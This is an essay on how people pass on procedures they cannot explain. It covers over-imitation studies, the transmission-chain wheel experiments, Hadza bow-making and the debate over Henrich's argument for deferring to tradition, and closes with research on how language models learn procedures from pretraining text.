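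But mistaken beliefs can't be the whole explanation. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* describes an experiment with familiar, easily understood objects in which 62% of the children still copied a useless action at least once. Older children copied more. Children who copied an action later rated it as sillier than children who left it out did. Adults also copy useless tool actions more faithfully than preschool children, according to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*. If people copied useless steps only because they didn't know how things work, adults should copy them less than children do.

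People might also copy for social reasons. A child may take the demonstration as a rule about how people do the task, much as guests clink glasses before they drink, or she may want the demonstrator to like her. In pilot tests, children told Horner and Whiten they thought the game was about copying, and were eager to show how well they could do it. In the main experiment, the demonstrator therefore left the room and told the children she couldn't see them, but they still copied her. They usually put the bolt and the door back before calling her in, which hid what they had done.

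This makes it less likely that the children were trying to please her, but a child who thinks she has learned a rule may follow it in private. Both explanations fit the experiment in *Social Learning in the Real-World* less well. Adults and children who didn't know they were in an experiment, and had no social contact with the demonstrator, still copied useless actions at a high rate.

*Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* combines the two kinds of explanation. At first, children copied unfriendly demonstrators as much as friendly ones. They preferred the friendly ones only after they discovered that the task had more than one solution. People may therefore copy everything while they are unsure what works, and copy for social reasons once they know.

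*Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* mentions that researchers have linked the lack of overimitation in other animals to how little their traditions build up, though it adds that other animals may also be less able to represent things mentally. A habit of copying everything would preserve a recipe's useless steps along with the useful ones whose purpose is unclear, so a procedure can improve only if something else sorts the good steps from the bad.

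### A wheel that improved without explanation

In 2019 Maxime Derex, who had run the 2013 experiment on group size, published a study with Jean-François Bonnefon, Boyd and Mesoudi on whether people could improve a device without learning anything about how it works.

The device was a wheel that rolled down a one-metre sloping track. Each of its four spokes carried a weight of about 100 grams that could sit in any of 12 positions, which allowed 20,736 arrangements. Seventy students in Lille formed 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries at making the wheel faster and saw its speed after each try. The next student in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their speeds. Students earned money for their own wheels and for the next person's first two, so they had a reason to pass on good arrangements.

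Two things affect how fast this wheel goes. It spins up more easily when the weights are close to the axle, which gives it a lower moment of inertia. It also gets a better start if its centre of mass is high and towards the front, because it then falls forward. A student who moves a weight outwards to improve the start also makes the wheel harder to spin.

The average speed on a student's last try rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would reach about 154 metres per hour, so the chains closed about 70% of the gap in four handovers.

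After building their wheels, the students looked at ten pairs of pictures and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether there would be no difference. The first generation got 4.6 right on average and the fifth got 4.5. Random guessing would average 3.3. The results are consistent with a change of between −0.34 and +0.25 points per generation, or between a loss of 1.4 and a gain of 1.0 over the whole chain. Understanding may have improved a little, but by much less than the wheels did.

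The students, however, tended to put the centre of mass in the middle of the wheel or in the quarter where it helps, so they had useful intuitions that the test may not have captured. They also found out within seconds whether a change had worked. The experiment is good evidence that selective retention can improve a technique beyond what people can explain when results are quick and visible, as they are with bows and kayaks. It provides no evidence about practices like cassava processing, where the results that matter come years later.

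### When the reasons come along too

Another 70 students did the same task but could also pass on a theory by finishing the sentence "The wheel covers the distance faster when…" in no more than 340 characters. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Understanding hardly changed either, although the last students in these chains did slightly better than their counterparts.

Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 got one only about keeping the weights near the axle, 17 got one only about the centre of mass, and 18 got one about neither. Only six got a complete theory, which covered both.

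Partial theories narrowed what people tried. Students who had read that the weights should be near the axle built compact, balanced wheels. They answered more of the questions about weight near the axle correctly, and fewer of the questions about the centre of mass. Students who inherited the centre-of-mass theory built lopsided wheels and showed the opposite pattern in their answers. Some students without a theory had happened to build only balanced wheels, and they too understood the centre of mass less well. This suggests that the theories reduced understanding by limiting the range of wheels people saw. These patterns come from exploratory analyses, so they are weaker evidence than the planned comparison of speeds.

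There were only two things to understand, so better understanding of one made up for worse understanding of the other. Derex and his colleagues argue that a real tool such as a bow has many more, so understanding one better would not compensate for understanding all the rest worse. The British navy's belief in acid had a similar effect, since it drew attention to how sour a juice was and away from the other differences between lemons and limes.

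The Lille result is evidence against the general claim that passing on reasons helps, but it doesn't test the case O'Madagain and Tomasello care about most. They expect reasons to help when people have to change something, and the wheel and track stayed the same throughout. A better test would introduce heavier weights or a steeper track halfway down the chain and compare how quickly students with and without theories adapted.

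### Disputes over the wheel

The strongest opposition came from Osiurak and Reynaud in Lyon. In *The elephant in the room*, they argue that researchers have explained cumulative culture mainly by social abilities such as imitation and teaching, and have neglected the role of thinking about the physical world. They emphasise technical reasoning, the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects and apply what one learns in one situation to another.

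Osiurak and Reynaud were still writing that article when the Lille study appeared and seemed to contradict it. According to *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, they noticed a few weeks later that "no difference" was never the correct answer on the test. Students who expected each of the three answers to be correct about equally often might have chosen it for a third of the questions.

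That could hide some learning, but probably not all of it. Suppose students choose "no difference" on a third of the questions whatever they know, and their accuracy on the rest rises from 60% to 80%. Their score out of 10 would rise from 4 to 5.3, compared with 6 to 8 on a test without that option. Any gain would be a third smaller, and so easier to miss in a small study.

The Lyon team built their own wheel in November 2019 and repeated the experiment in early 2020, with two longer tests that left out the "no difference" answer. They also tested a control group who never used the wheel. The wheels got faster again, but this time understanding rose too. According to a later summary of the Lyon results, people who worked on the wheel without inheriting anything also came to understand it better than people who never used it.

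If understanding rises as the wheels get faster, the faster wheels could just as well have caused the understanding as the reverse, because someone who inherits a fast wheel has a better example to learn from. To find out whether understanding helps, an experimenter could give some students a short lesson on the physics and see whether their chains build faster wheels.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version of the wheel experiment in Gothenburg, with 90 people in 18 chains (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*). Everyone could pass on a theory. In six chains an experimenter also asked people to explain their reasoning as they worked, and in another six people passed on their two best wheels instead of their last two. Neither change made a clear difference, and the wheels improved much as they had in Lille and Lyon.

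The researchers measured understanding with a version of the Lille picture test that left out the "no difference" answer, and with a score from 0 to 4 for how much correct information each person's written theory contained.

| Experiment | Measure of understanding | Did it rise as the wheels got faster? |
|---|---|---|
| Lille | 10 picture questions, including "no difference" | No |
| Lyon | Two tests of 24 questions, without "no difference" | Yes |
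| Gothenburg | 10 picture questions, without "no difference" | Slightly, but people with higher scores did not build faster wheels |
| Gothenburg | Quality of the written theory | Yes, for four generations, and people with better theories built faster wheels |

Högberg and colleagues reasonably conclude that the design of the picture test was flawed, because people practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them. The Lille students may therefore have learned something that the test couldn't detect.

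Their own measure has a different weakness. Everyone after the first generation read the previous person's theory before writing one, so a student could write a good theory by repeating a good one. The scores might have risen because the sentences were improving, even if the students' understanding was not. The fifth generation, who knew that nobody would read their theories, wrote worse ones, which the researchers attributed to a lack of motivation.

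Högberg and colleagues also doubt that the task resembles toolmaking. People set the weights with sliders on a computer, and many were surprised to learn that the wheel was real. The weights started in the middle of each spoke, which may have hinted at where to put them. People often did slightly worse on their first try than the person before them, apparently because they wanted to experiment. Högberg and colleagues conclude that social learning can't be separated from causal reasoning and that the two probably evolved together. That may be true, but their objections to the wheel experiment also apply to this conclusion.

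Bluet, Reynaud and colleagues (2025), in *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach*, used brain scans to look for technical reasoning. People watched someone make a tool, watched someone make it while pointing out the important parts, or saw only the tool at three stages of completion. Comparison videos showed someone moving objects around. A region of the left parietal lobe that earlier studies had linked to reasoning about tools was more active when people watched someone make a tool, with or without teaching.

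The researchers had predicted the same response to all three stages but didn't find it. They suspect that a few seconds per stage was too little time for viewers to work out how the tool came about. Activity in that region doesn't show that anyone reasoned correctly, and the researchers say future work has to test whether it goes with better understanding. Still, the result suggests that people who copy a toolmaker also think about the tool, at least while they watch.

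*Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, a study of basket-making, attributes much of its participants' success in making and improving baskets to causal reasoning. It suggests that people can often work out how to make a simple tool by examining one, but that this becomes less plausible as the tool's construction becomes more opaque.

### What Hadza bow-makers know

Students in a laboratory have twenty minutes with an unfamiliar wheel, so their ignorance may be weak evidence of how well people understand a tool they depend on for food. Jacob Harris, Boyd and Brian Wood therefore studied the Hadza, who hunt and gather in north-central Tanzania. According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies*, more than 95% of Hadza men own a bow, and boys start making their own at about three.

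Harris and Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow-makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps. They asked how small changes to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the noise. For example, they asked whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the bow were harder to draw, and what would happen if the string sat farther from the bow. They then compared the answers with experiments and engineering research on bows.

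The Hadza bow-makers understood some of these trade-offs but not others. Older men didn't know more than younger ones, and no one knew significantly more than the rest. Some design choices seemed to follow custom rather than an attempt to get the best performance. Yet the bows are powerful and versatile, and hunters use them to provide most of the meat their families eat.

If men learned the mechanics of bows from experience, the oldest should have given the best answers. But a boy who starts at three may have learned all that experience can teach him by fifteen, the age of the youngest men in the study. Skilled makers also often know things they can't put into words, so a man might stop shaving a piece of wood at the right moment and still answer a question about it wrongly. Harris and his colleagues tested what bow-makers can predict, and a test of their unspoken knowledge would have to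 involve making bows.

The interviews also can't show how the Hadza bow came about. The people who introduced a feature may have understood it, and their descendants may have kept the feature but lost the reason for it, as teachers of handshaking do in the example from the first section. The study does show that a community can keep making a complex and very useful tool that none of its makers fully understands. Harris doesn't treat causal understanding and cultural accumulation as mutually exclusive explanations, since the bow-makers did understand some important features.

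### Choosing whom to learn from

In the wheel experiments, people inherited from whoever came before them, but most learners outside a laboratory have some choice about whom they learn from. Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues studied how much that choice matters with 3,450 people in 20 online populations, and reported the results in 2022 in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*.

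Each participant saw six images in a row and had to put them into a hidden order. She could compare any two, and they swapped places if they were in the wrong order. She earned more for making fewer comparisons, so she had to find an efficient method.

People often arrived at methods that computer scientists already know. In selection sort, a person compares the image in first place with each of the others, then the one in second place with each of those after it, and so on. This always works and always takes the same 15 comparisons. In gnome sort, the person compares neighbours. When a pair swaps, they keep comparing the image that moved towards the start with the one before it until a pair doesn't swap, then return to where they left off.

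Gnome sort needs only five comparisons if the images start in the right order, never more than 15, and about 11 on average across all possible starting orders. But it is harder to learn, because each step depends on the result of the one before, and she has to remember where she was.

The 150 people in the first generation worked alone, and 26 of them used selection sort and 20 used gnome sort. In each of the next 11 generations, participants saw eight people from the previous generation and chose up to three to learn from. Participants in only half of the populations could see how well each person had done.

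When people couldn't see who had done well, selection sort came to dominate nine of the ten populations. When they could, gnome sort dominated eight of ten, and more than half of the participants in the last two generations used it. Scores in the last four generations averaged 0.51 out of 1 for people who had this information, 0.43 for those who didn't, and 0.33 for people who had worked alone.

Gnome sort spread even though about 65% of participants who learned from a top performer did not become top performers themselves. A rough calculation shows how a method can survive such losses. Suppose that 35% of learners who see an expert master the method, and that nobody reinvents it. If learners pick three people at random, the share of experts settles at about 5%. If they see eight people and can spot any expert among them, it settles at about 34%.

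The experiment supports an assumption behind Henrich's explanation of the Tasmanian losses, that learners who seek out the most skilled people can preserve a difficult skill. It doesn't show that they can do so without understanding it, because Thompson and colleagues didn't measure understanding separately. Nobody can use gnome sort by memorising a list of moves, so learners had to understand at least the rule for when to turn back. In a follow-up study, learners learned this rule mainly from watching demonstrations, and written descriptions helped less.

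The participants also saw accurate scores for exactly what the experimenters rewarded, which a girl choosing between cassava cooks does not.

In another follow-up, people worked alone for 52 rounds, as many as four generations had in total. They did worse than people who could choose successful teachers to copy, but better than people who had to choose without knowing which teachers were successful.

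Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* that even that comparison is hard to interpret. A person who works alone for a long time improves with practice and keeps all her discoveries between rounds, though she may get bored. In a chain, each new person has to start learning again and receives only part of what earlier members found. Derex and colleagues had 570 people play a game of making totem poles, some alone for one long session, some alone on four separate days, and some in chains or groups. Scores in the chains rose from one generation to the next, and larger groups did better than smaller ones.

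They also argue that no laboratory experiment can test the strongest claim about cumulative culture, which is that it produces things no one could invent alone in a lifetime. In their longest condition, a lone learner had 100 minutes.

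## Is it rational to follow a practice nobody can explain? The debate since 2015

A Hadza man can make a good bow without knowing all the reasons for its design. It doesn't follow that he should leave alone the features he can't explain. The debate over that question mostly starts from Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, which came out in late 2015 with a 2016 date. Written as premises, its case for deference is:

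1. Opacity: people often can't tell what the steps of an inherited procedure do, or which ones matter.
2. Selection: such procedures usually benefit the people who follow them, because earlier generations kept the versions that did better.
3. Judgement: someone who changes a procedure by her own reasoning will often remove a step that matters, and may not find out until it is too late.
4. Stakes: removing a step that matters does more harm than removing a useless one saves in effort.
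5. Conclusion: someone who can't explain an inherited procedure should usually follow it unchanged.

Henrich argues for opacity, selection and judgement. He says less about the stakes, though he admits that processing cassava takes a quarter of a Tukanoan woman's day. He concludes that natural selection favoured people who took such practices on faith, which isn't quite advice to anyone alive now. Selection favours traits that leave more descendants, and people want other things as well. *The swashbuckling anthropologist* (2017), the philosopher Ellen Clarke and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's review of Henrich's book, illustrates this with the contraceptive pill, which serves its purpose very well by reducing biological fitness.

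Some of the earlier critics fit easily into this scheme. Edgerton and Singh deny the selection premise, at least for many customs. Mercier and Morin deny the opacity premise for cassava, since a cook who wants sour bread knows why she lets the dough stand.

### Explorers and insiders

Much of Henrich's evidence for the judgement premise comes from European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well, including Arctic lands that the Inuit counted among their richest hunting grounds. To catch a seal there, he explains, a hunter has to find a breathing hole under the snow, check by smell that a seal still uses it, and feel its shape with a curved piece of antler. Then he covers the hole, leaves a bit of down there, and drives in a harpoon when the down moves. The explorers were clever young men who were well fed at first and had some experience of the wilderness, but they didn't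 work this out in time.

In a June 2019 book review on his blog, Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander drew a stronger conclusion than Henrich did. He wrote that "for basically all of history, using reason would get you killed". In his view, people reason badly because evolution selected against those who questioned inherited practices.

But the explorers are weak evidence for that. They had to rebuild the whole local tradition within months, while Henrich's Tukanoan mother already has it and wants to change one step. Someone could easily fail at the explorers' task and still be good at hers. The psychologist Steven Pinker claims in his 2021 book on rationality that hunter-gatherers think critically all the time and distrust arguments from authority. He and Henrich could both be right about different activities, since a tracker soon learns whether he read the footprints correctly,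 but a cassava cook doesn't learn whether her bread damaged anyone's nerves.

Alexander also suggested that cultures protect their traditions from questioning by teaching that people who don't conform are witches, that God punishes those who break strange rules, or that a prince lost his empire by ignoring a wizard's odd advice. This is plausible, but it counts against the selection premise, because such teachings protect useless and harmful customs just as well as good ones. If people are too frightened to drop any custom, a custom's survival is very little evidence that it works.

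A week later Alexander published readers' objections on Slate Star Codex in *Highlights From The Comments On Cultural Evolution* (2019). One reader pointed out that the Inuit ate seal raw, though in Henrich's account the hunter carves a soapstone lamp because he must cook the meat. Another replied that the Inuit seem to have eaten fresh kills raw and cooked some of the meat at camp. Alexander excused the mistake as the kind of simplification he had made himself.

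Other readers questioned the claim, which Alexander had repeated, that Tasmanians lost the ability to make fire. One said a colleague from Africa had told him that everyone there knows cassava can make you sick, so farmers plant it away from children and goats and mostly save it for famines. This is one man's remark, reported secondhand, and the konzo figures show that knowing about the danger hasn't always been enough to prevent poisoning. But it suggests that Henrich's contrast between wise Amazonians and uninformed Africans is too simple.

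Henrich had also described experiments in which infants of eight to eighteen months were reluctant to touch unfamiliar plants until they saw an adult eat from one. A parent of two objected that neither child had shown this caution and that the younger still had to learn not to eat grass. Alexander asked the mother of a two-year-old, who said her son had also put random plants in his mouth from a young age. Alexander called this suspicious. The anecdotes make it harder to believe that the caution protects many children, but they don't refute the experiments, because a baby who hesitates for a few seconds in a laboratory may still eat grass in the garden.

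One of these readers distrusted the whole book after finding the error about seals. That seems excessive, since the argument doesn't depend on how the Inuit cooked. Still, errors that all make tradition look more impressive are a reason to check the other examples.

Another reader applied the argument to itself and called the result Chesterton's meta-fence. He argued that modern democracies with market economies have long removed customs whose purpose nobody can state, with decent results. If a practice's age is a reason to keep it, traditionalists should also hesitate to interfere with the practice of removing such customs.

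A third asked whether people will one day discover that college, with all its visible waste, had a hidden benefit comparable to removing cyanide. He also considered that people may invent wasteful rituals all the time and only occasionally hit on a good one. Alexander took the first possibility seriously, noting that universities somehow pay for a lot of basic research and make it hard for rich interests to capture a field. This worry about reform is reasonable, but it could be used to defend any institution. It becomes an argument only when somebody names the benefit, as Alexander did, and others can check it.

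By 2025 Scott Alexander was giving the other side equal space. In *Book Review*, on his later blog Astral Codex Ten, he compared Henrich with Edgerton, who has just as many examples but draws the opposite conclusion.

### What reason has to beat

The blogger Ben Hoffman, in *Reason isn't magic* (2019), objected mainly to the stakes and judgement premises. He asked whether anyone had compared the hours people save by processing cassava less thoroughly with the illness that follows. Many people who know convenience food may shorten their lives eat it anyway.

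Suppose a shorter recipe saves two hours a day, or 730 hours a year, which is about eighteen forty-hour weeks. In areas with konzo, the disease usually disables 1% to 5% of people. If each member of a family of six ran that risk independently, the chance that at least one became disabled would be 6% to 26%. Those areas are short of protein and often of food, so the figures probably overstate the danger to a family that eats fish. Many families would still refuse to accept a 6% chance of paralysis in exchange for eighteen weeks of free time each year, but the trade isn't foolish, and a very poor mother might accept it. Hoffman is right that the argument needs this comparison of time saved and risk, which Henrich omits by ending his story with sickness and early death.

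He also thinks the cassava story compares change with no change, although it is presented as a comparison of reason with tradition. The people who took up the crop in Africa were trying to get by, not carrying out a programme of rational inquiry, and a day's thought is enough to find out which steps make the roots palatable. Someone seriously trying to improve her life by reasoning wouldn't stop there. It would be strange to give up on reasoning because one day of it, by an untrained person, did worse than centuries of trial and error.

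More days of thought wouldn't have helped one mother in a kitchen much. Dufour's team needed a laboratory to measure the cyanide left in cassava. Goldberger and Elvehjem's generation of doctors and chemists took decades to find out what was missing from maize, and naval doctors in good faith blamed scurvy on tainted meat for years. Reasoning did beat tradition in these cases, but it was the shared reasoning of many people with equipment.

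Finally, Hoffman objects to how people choose examples. Cassava is famous because its harm is so hard to notice, so it shows reason at its worst. A fair comparison would also count the harms that reasoning prevented. Even a perfect reasoner sometimes makes a change that was a good bet but turns out badly, and tradition sometimes makes things worse too.

### Why would copying favour good designs?

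Clarke and Heyes ask a more basic question about the selection premise: why should people copy hammers that work well more often than hammers that don't? If people can recognise a good hammer, they are smart and the process isn't blind, which goes against Henrich's claim that culture is smarter than we are. If they can't, it is unclear why hammers should improve at all.

Suppose half the cooks in a region use a safe recipe and half use a quick one, and learners happen to copy cooks with the safe recipe 5% more often. After 50 generations, about 92% of cooks use the safe recipe. If learners copy both equally, the share stays at about half, apart from chance. If they copy cooks with the quick recipe 5% more often because those cooks look less tired, only about 8% end up using the safe one. A tendency too small for anyone to notice in a lifetime can therefore determine which recipe most cooks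 use, so the argument needs some reason to expect that the tendency favors the safe one.

Clarke and Heyes suggest, on Henrich's behalf, how copying could favor good tools. People prefer to copy those who are older, successful or admired, and if such people are more likely to use good tools, learners could pick up those tools by accident. But each preference raises a problem. Old people may have better tools because they spent their lives improving them by trial and error, in which case the improvement comes from individual learning. Copying successful people requires learners to recognize who is successful. Admiration may follow generosity, and copying generous people could make a society more generous without improving its tools. Unless good design makes a tool more likely to be copied, the process spreads whatever gets copied most easily, whether or not it works well.

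Clarke and Heyes also complain that Henrich doesn't distinguish between several kinds of selection. In a passage that Alexander reproduced in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy* (2019), Henrich describes how groups in the New Guinea Highlands compete by raising pigs. They use pigs to secure alliances, repay debts and obtain wives, so groups that raise more pigs grow. A custom of careful pig-keeping could spread because the groups that have it have more children and replace their neighbours, or because the neighbours adopt it. Clarke and Heyes point out that these two processes have different consequences for human genes. The difference also matters for the selection premise. Neighbours who adopt the custom can see the pigs, so their choice isn't blind, and the case offers little support for trusting customs whose benefits nobody can see.

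I don't think this refutes Henrich, and Clarke and Heyes don't claim that it does.

In Fiji, young women correct what they learned at home by watching respected older women, which suggests one way that copying could produce well-designed practices. This has to be shown case by case, however, and for most unexplained practices nobody has looked for such a link.

### Finding the reasons afterwards

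People who follow a practice can usually give a reason for it when an outsider asks. The psychologist Fiery Cushman argues in *Rationalization is rational* (2020) that such reasons can be useful even when they are invented. In a rationalization, a person acts first, then makes up the beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible, and often adopts them. Habits, instincts and social norms also shape behaviour, and they can contain information that the person has never put into words. By asking what would justify her behaviour, she may recover some of it in a form she can reason with. Cushman calls this a useful fiction, because the reasons didn't cause the act but may still be true.

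Suppose a woman has never eaten a certain mushroom because her family doesn't, and she would otherwise guess that one mushroom in ten is poisonous. If families end up avoiding 90% of poisonous mushrooms and 30% of harmless ones, her family's habit raises the chance that this one is poisonous to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.3} = 25\%.$$

Her habit gives her some evidence that the mushroom is poisonous, but if she tells her daughter that it is, she is still probably wrong. If families avoid mushrooms for reasons unrelated to poison, the habit gives her no evidence and the chance stays at 10%. Cushman's thesis therefore depends on the selection premise, because rationalization can only extract information that some earlier process put into the habit.

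In a commentary on the article, Thomas and Sarnecka object to the thesis, arguing that rationalization sometimes helps people make better decisions by making their beliefs less accurate. For example, someone who can't leave a dull job might do it better if they believe it is important. Stafford's commentary, *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, disputes how well researchers have established the phenomenon.

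An invented reason can also lead people to abandon the practice. Some Fijian women said that eating shark in pregnancy gives the baby rough skin. Alexander imagines an independent-minded girl who sees that this makes no biological sense and breaks the taboo. If she had heard only that women avoid shark in pregnancy, she would have had no theory to refute. Alexander adds that her child would have birth defects, but this overstates the danger, since most of these fish are harmless and shark is among the least toxic on the list.

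In a 2022 book chapter, Charley Wu, Natalia Vélez and Cushman applied the same idea to learning from other people. Copying someone's actions takes little thought but transfers badly to new situations. Working out the goals and beliefs behind them takes more thought but is more flexible. For example, a newcomer who follows a colleague to the station can memorise the turns, but if a road closes, she needs to know that the colleague was heading for the station to find another way there. If she also works out that the colleague took the long way round because the footbridge floods, she can use that knowledge on other trips.

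Neither kind of learning is always better, so it can make sense to copy the actions first and infer the rest only when it is worth the effort. Participants in Cushman's fishing experiment with Roberts-Gaal and Bolic did something similar, passing on information about baits in stable worlds and about goals in changing ones. But a learner may infer the wrong goal, as Henrich's Tukanoan mother does when she decides that the recipe is for removing bitterness.

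### Does inheritance end the regress?

Copying an inherited procedure seems to avoid the regress of deciding how long to deliberate, but there are two views on whether it does.

On one view, selection outside the person has already ended the regress of deciding how to decide. A girl who learns a recipe from her mother doesn't decide how long to think about it or whether to copy it. Earlier generations tested the recipe, and evolution gave her the tendency to copy. Whether she does well depends on how good those processes were. She doesn't need to prove that they are reliable, just as she doesn't need to prove that her eyes are reliable before she crosses a road.

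The other view is that she still has to choose whom to copy and when to stop copying. Her mother and her mother-in-law may use different recipes, or she may move to a place where the roots are more toxic. Henrich himself describes people who also stopped deliberating, rushed to imitate an eminent Everest climber, and froze to death.

Defenders of the first view can reply that choosing whom to copy needn't involve deliberation. Clarke and Heyes give the best support for this, although they are criticising Henrich. They argue that when learners copy older people, majorities or successful people, it is almost always because these people catch their attention. Adults are bigger, majorities are more numerous, and successful people are close to good things. Many other animals show the same preferences. People compare several models and deliberately decide which to follow only in exceptional cases.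 If so, most copying involves no choice that could start a regress.

Clarke and Heyes also think people may learn from their culture how to learn from others. Henrich says that we culturally learn from whom to learn, but he treats the main abilities as genetic. Clarke and Heyes cite a study that tested more than 100 babies on 11 gestures in their first nine weeks and found no evidence that newborns can imitate. In a large study of twins, genes accounted for only 30% of the differences in how well two-year-olds imitate. If people inherit their habits of copying from their culture, the regress stops at another inherited practice, and someone who doubts the recipe has the same grounds for doubting the habit that led her to it.

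This reply explains how people stop deliberating, but it doesn't show that they stop in a good place, which is the part of the regress that worried philosophers. The defender can answer that reasoning has the same problem. People trust their reasoning before they have any proof that it is reliable, and nobody could begin if they had to prove it first. John Schilling, a reader of Alexander's blog, made a related point about modern knowledge. A student who looks up Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, relies on tradition as much as someone who obeys the elders, and the authority she relies on probably couldn't derive the number either. Schilling concluded that reasoning needs tradition as an input, and that a rational person judges how reliable each tradition is.

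But inheriting a practice was supposed to spare people that judgment. Even if copying and reasoning deserve equal trust in general, that doesn't help a cook whose recipe conflicts with her reasoning. Once she has noticed the conflict, she can't go back to following the recipe as the girl does. She has to compare the two using her rough estimates, and stop comparing at some point.

The first view therefore seems right about people who never raise the question, and the second about people who do. Inheritance can still make the second group's problem smaller. A critical social learner follows a practice by default and questions it only when it fails, so she has a rule about when to think. She could add other signals, such as a new crop, a change in diet, or respected people who disagree. She might have inherited these rules too, since proverbs about when to listen to one's elders are common.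 Nobody can show that the rules are the best possible ones, but if she inherited them, other people have lived by them. That gives her some reason to rely on them in deciding when to stop deliberating, provided those people's lives resembled hers and somebody could see how they turned out.

### Should a family drop a step?

Consider a family that thinks one step of its recipe is useless. It can keep the step, or leave it out for a year and go back if something goes wrong. Let $c$ be the yearly effort the step takes, $T$ the number of years the family will go on cooking, and $p$ the chance that the step matters. If it does matter, let $h$ be the harm done during the trial year, $d$ the chance that the family notices, and $H$ the total harm if it doesn't notice and never goes back. Keeping the step costs $cT$. The trial has an expected cost of

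$$p\,\big[d\,(h + c(T-1)) + (1-d)\,H\big].$$

Suppose a step in a procedure costs 1 a year for 20 years, or 20 in total, and there is a 20% chance that it matters. If it does, dropping it permanently would do harm worth 200.

| If the step matters, leaving it out... | $h$ | $d$ | Expected cost of the trial | The trial is better if $p$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| does mild harm that shows at once, like bread that fails to rise | 5 | 100% | 4.8 | 83% |
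| does slow harm that is hard to trace, like chronic poisoning | 5 | 10% | 36.5 | 11% |
| does permanent harm that shows at once | 200 | 100% | 43.8 | 9% |

When the risk is bread that fails to rise, the family should try skipping the step even if it suspects the step is useful. In the other two cases, it should keep the step unless it has good reason to think the step is very probably useless. The stakes are the same in the first two rows, and only the chance of noticing a mistake differs. Tradition deserves the most deference where mistakes are hard to see or impossible to undo, and much less elsewhere. The numbers are invented, but the ranking holds for a wide range of them.

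The effort a step takes also matters. The two-day wait in Tukanoan breadmaking takes hardly any work. If we set that effort at 0.1 a year instead of 1, a family facing slow, hidden harm should keep the wait unless the chance that it matters is below about 1%. Grating takes hours, so there is much more to gain by questioning it. But a woman who stopped grating would see at once that she couldn't make the bread, which is probably why nobody needs faith to keep that step.

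The hardest number to estimate is $p$. A laborious step that people have kept for generations is more likely to matter than an easy one, if they were free to drop it and could see what happened to families who did. Neither condition holds for chronic poisoning, so $p$ has to be estimated some other way.

A family might do better to change the other numbers. If a clinic can test urine for thiocyanate, the chance of noticing that the bread contains too much cyanide might rise from 10% to 95%. The expected loss from the trial would then fall from 36.5 to 6.6, making it clearly worthwhile even though the recipe and the family's doubts are the same. Adults could also try the bread first while the children eat the old kind. A pregnancy taboo can't be tested this way, because the child bears part of the risk and can't reverse the choice.

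Going back also requires somebody who still knows the step. The Polar Inuit could not return to kayaks once the people who could build them had died. If a grandmother keeps making bread the old way while the rest of the family tries the short recipe, the family can compare the two breads and return to the old recipe if they want to.

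## What language models absorb of human procedure

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, starts with only written records, whereas a family that doubts its recipe can watch the grandmother who still bakes the old way. In pretraining, the first stage of its development, the model learns to predict very large amounts of mostly human-written text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that came next more probable.

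Pretraining trains a model only to predict text, but people often write down how they do things, and a model that can carry out the steps will predict that writing better. For example, a page might show how to find the slope of the line through (1, 2) and (3, 10) by writing 10 − 2 = 8, 3 − 1 = 2, 8 ÷ 2 = 4. If the coordinates are whole numbers from −50 to 50, there are about 104 million such problems, which is far too many to memorise, but one short procedure solves nearly all of them.

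A model can learn a procedure like this without learning why it works. If 95% of recipes for a dish include soaking the roots after peeling them, a model that gives soaking a 95% probability at that point predicts the step well. Knowing what soaking does would improve its predictions only where a writer explains the step or changes it for a reason. Many people who follow inherited procedures couldn't have written the reasons down.

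### Which documents lie behind an answer

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the pretraining documents that shaped a model's answers. They used two Cohere models, with about 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and 5 million documents sampled from the text both models had learned from. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the highest mountain is, and 40 simple maths questions, such as (7 − 4) × 7.

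The exact way to find out whether a document mattered would be to retrain the model without it, which nobody can afford to do for millions of documents. The researchers instead estimated how an answer would change if a document counted for slightly more in training. Let $f$ be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its answer, and $L(x)$ its prediction error on document $x$. The estimated influence of $x$ is

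$$I(x) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x).$$

The gradients $\nabla f$ and $\nabla L(x)$ measure how the answer and the error depend on each parameter, and $H$ measures how sharply the total training error curves. A document has a high score if learning to predict it better also makes the answer more probable.

The table shows how often the answer to a question appeared in its 500 most influential documents.

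| Model | Factual questions | Maths questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The sample did contain the results of individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents outside the top 500. The influential documents mostly showed how to do that type of problem. Pages that explained how to calculate a slope, or gave code for it, appeared in the smaller model's top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions, and in the larger model's for all 20. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others that used different numbers.

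Ruis and colleagues could examine only a small part of the pretraining text, so the models may have relied on rare documents outside the sample that contain the answers. The researchers think this is unlikely, because the documents they found were plainly relevant, and because the pattern mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but needed no calculation. But they found that some of the overlap between questions came from the way writers lay out their steps. The slope of a line is also an easy case, since textbooks explain it. The study shows that models pick up procedures from text, but it can't show how they handle a procedure whose purpose nobody recorded.

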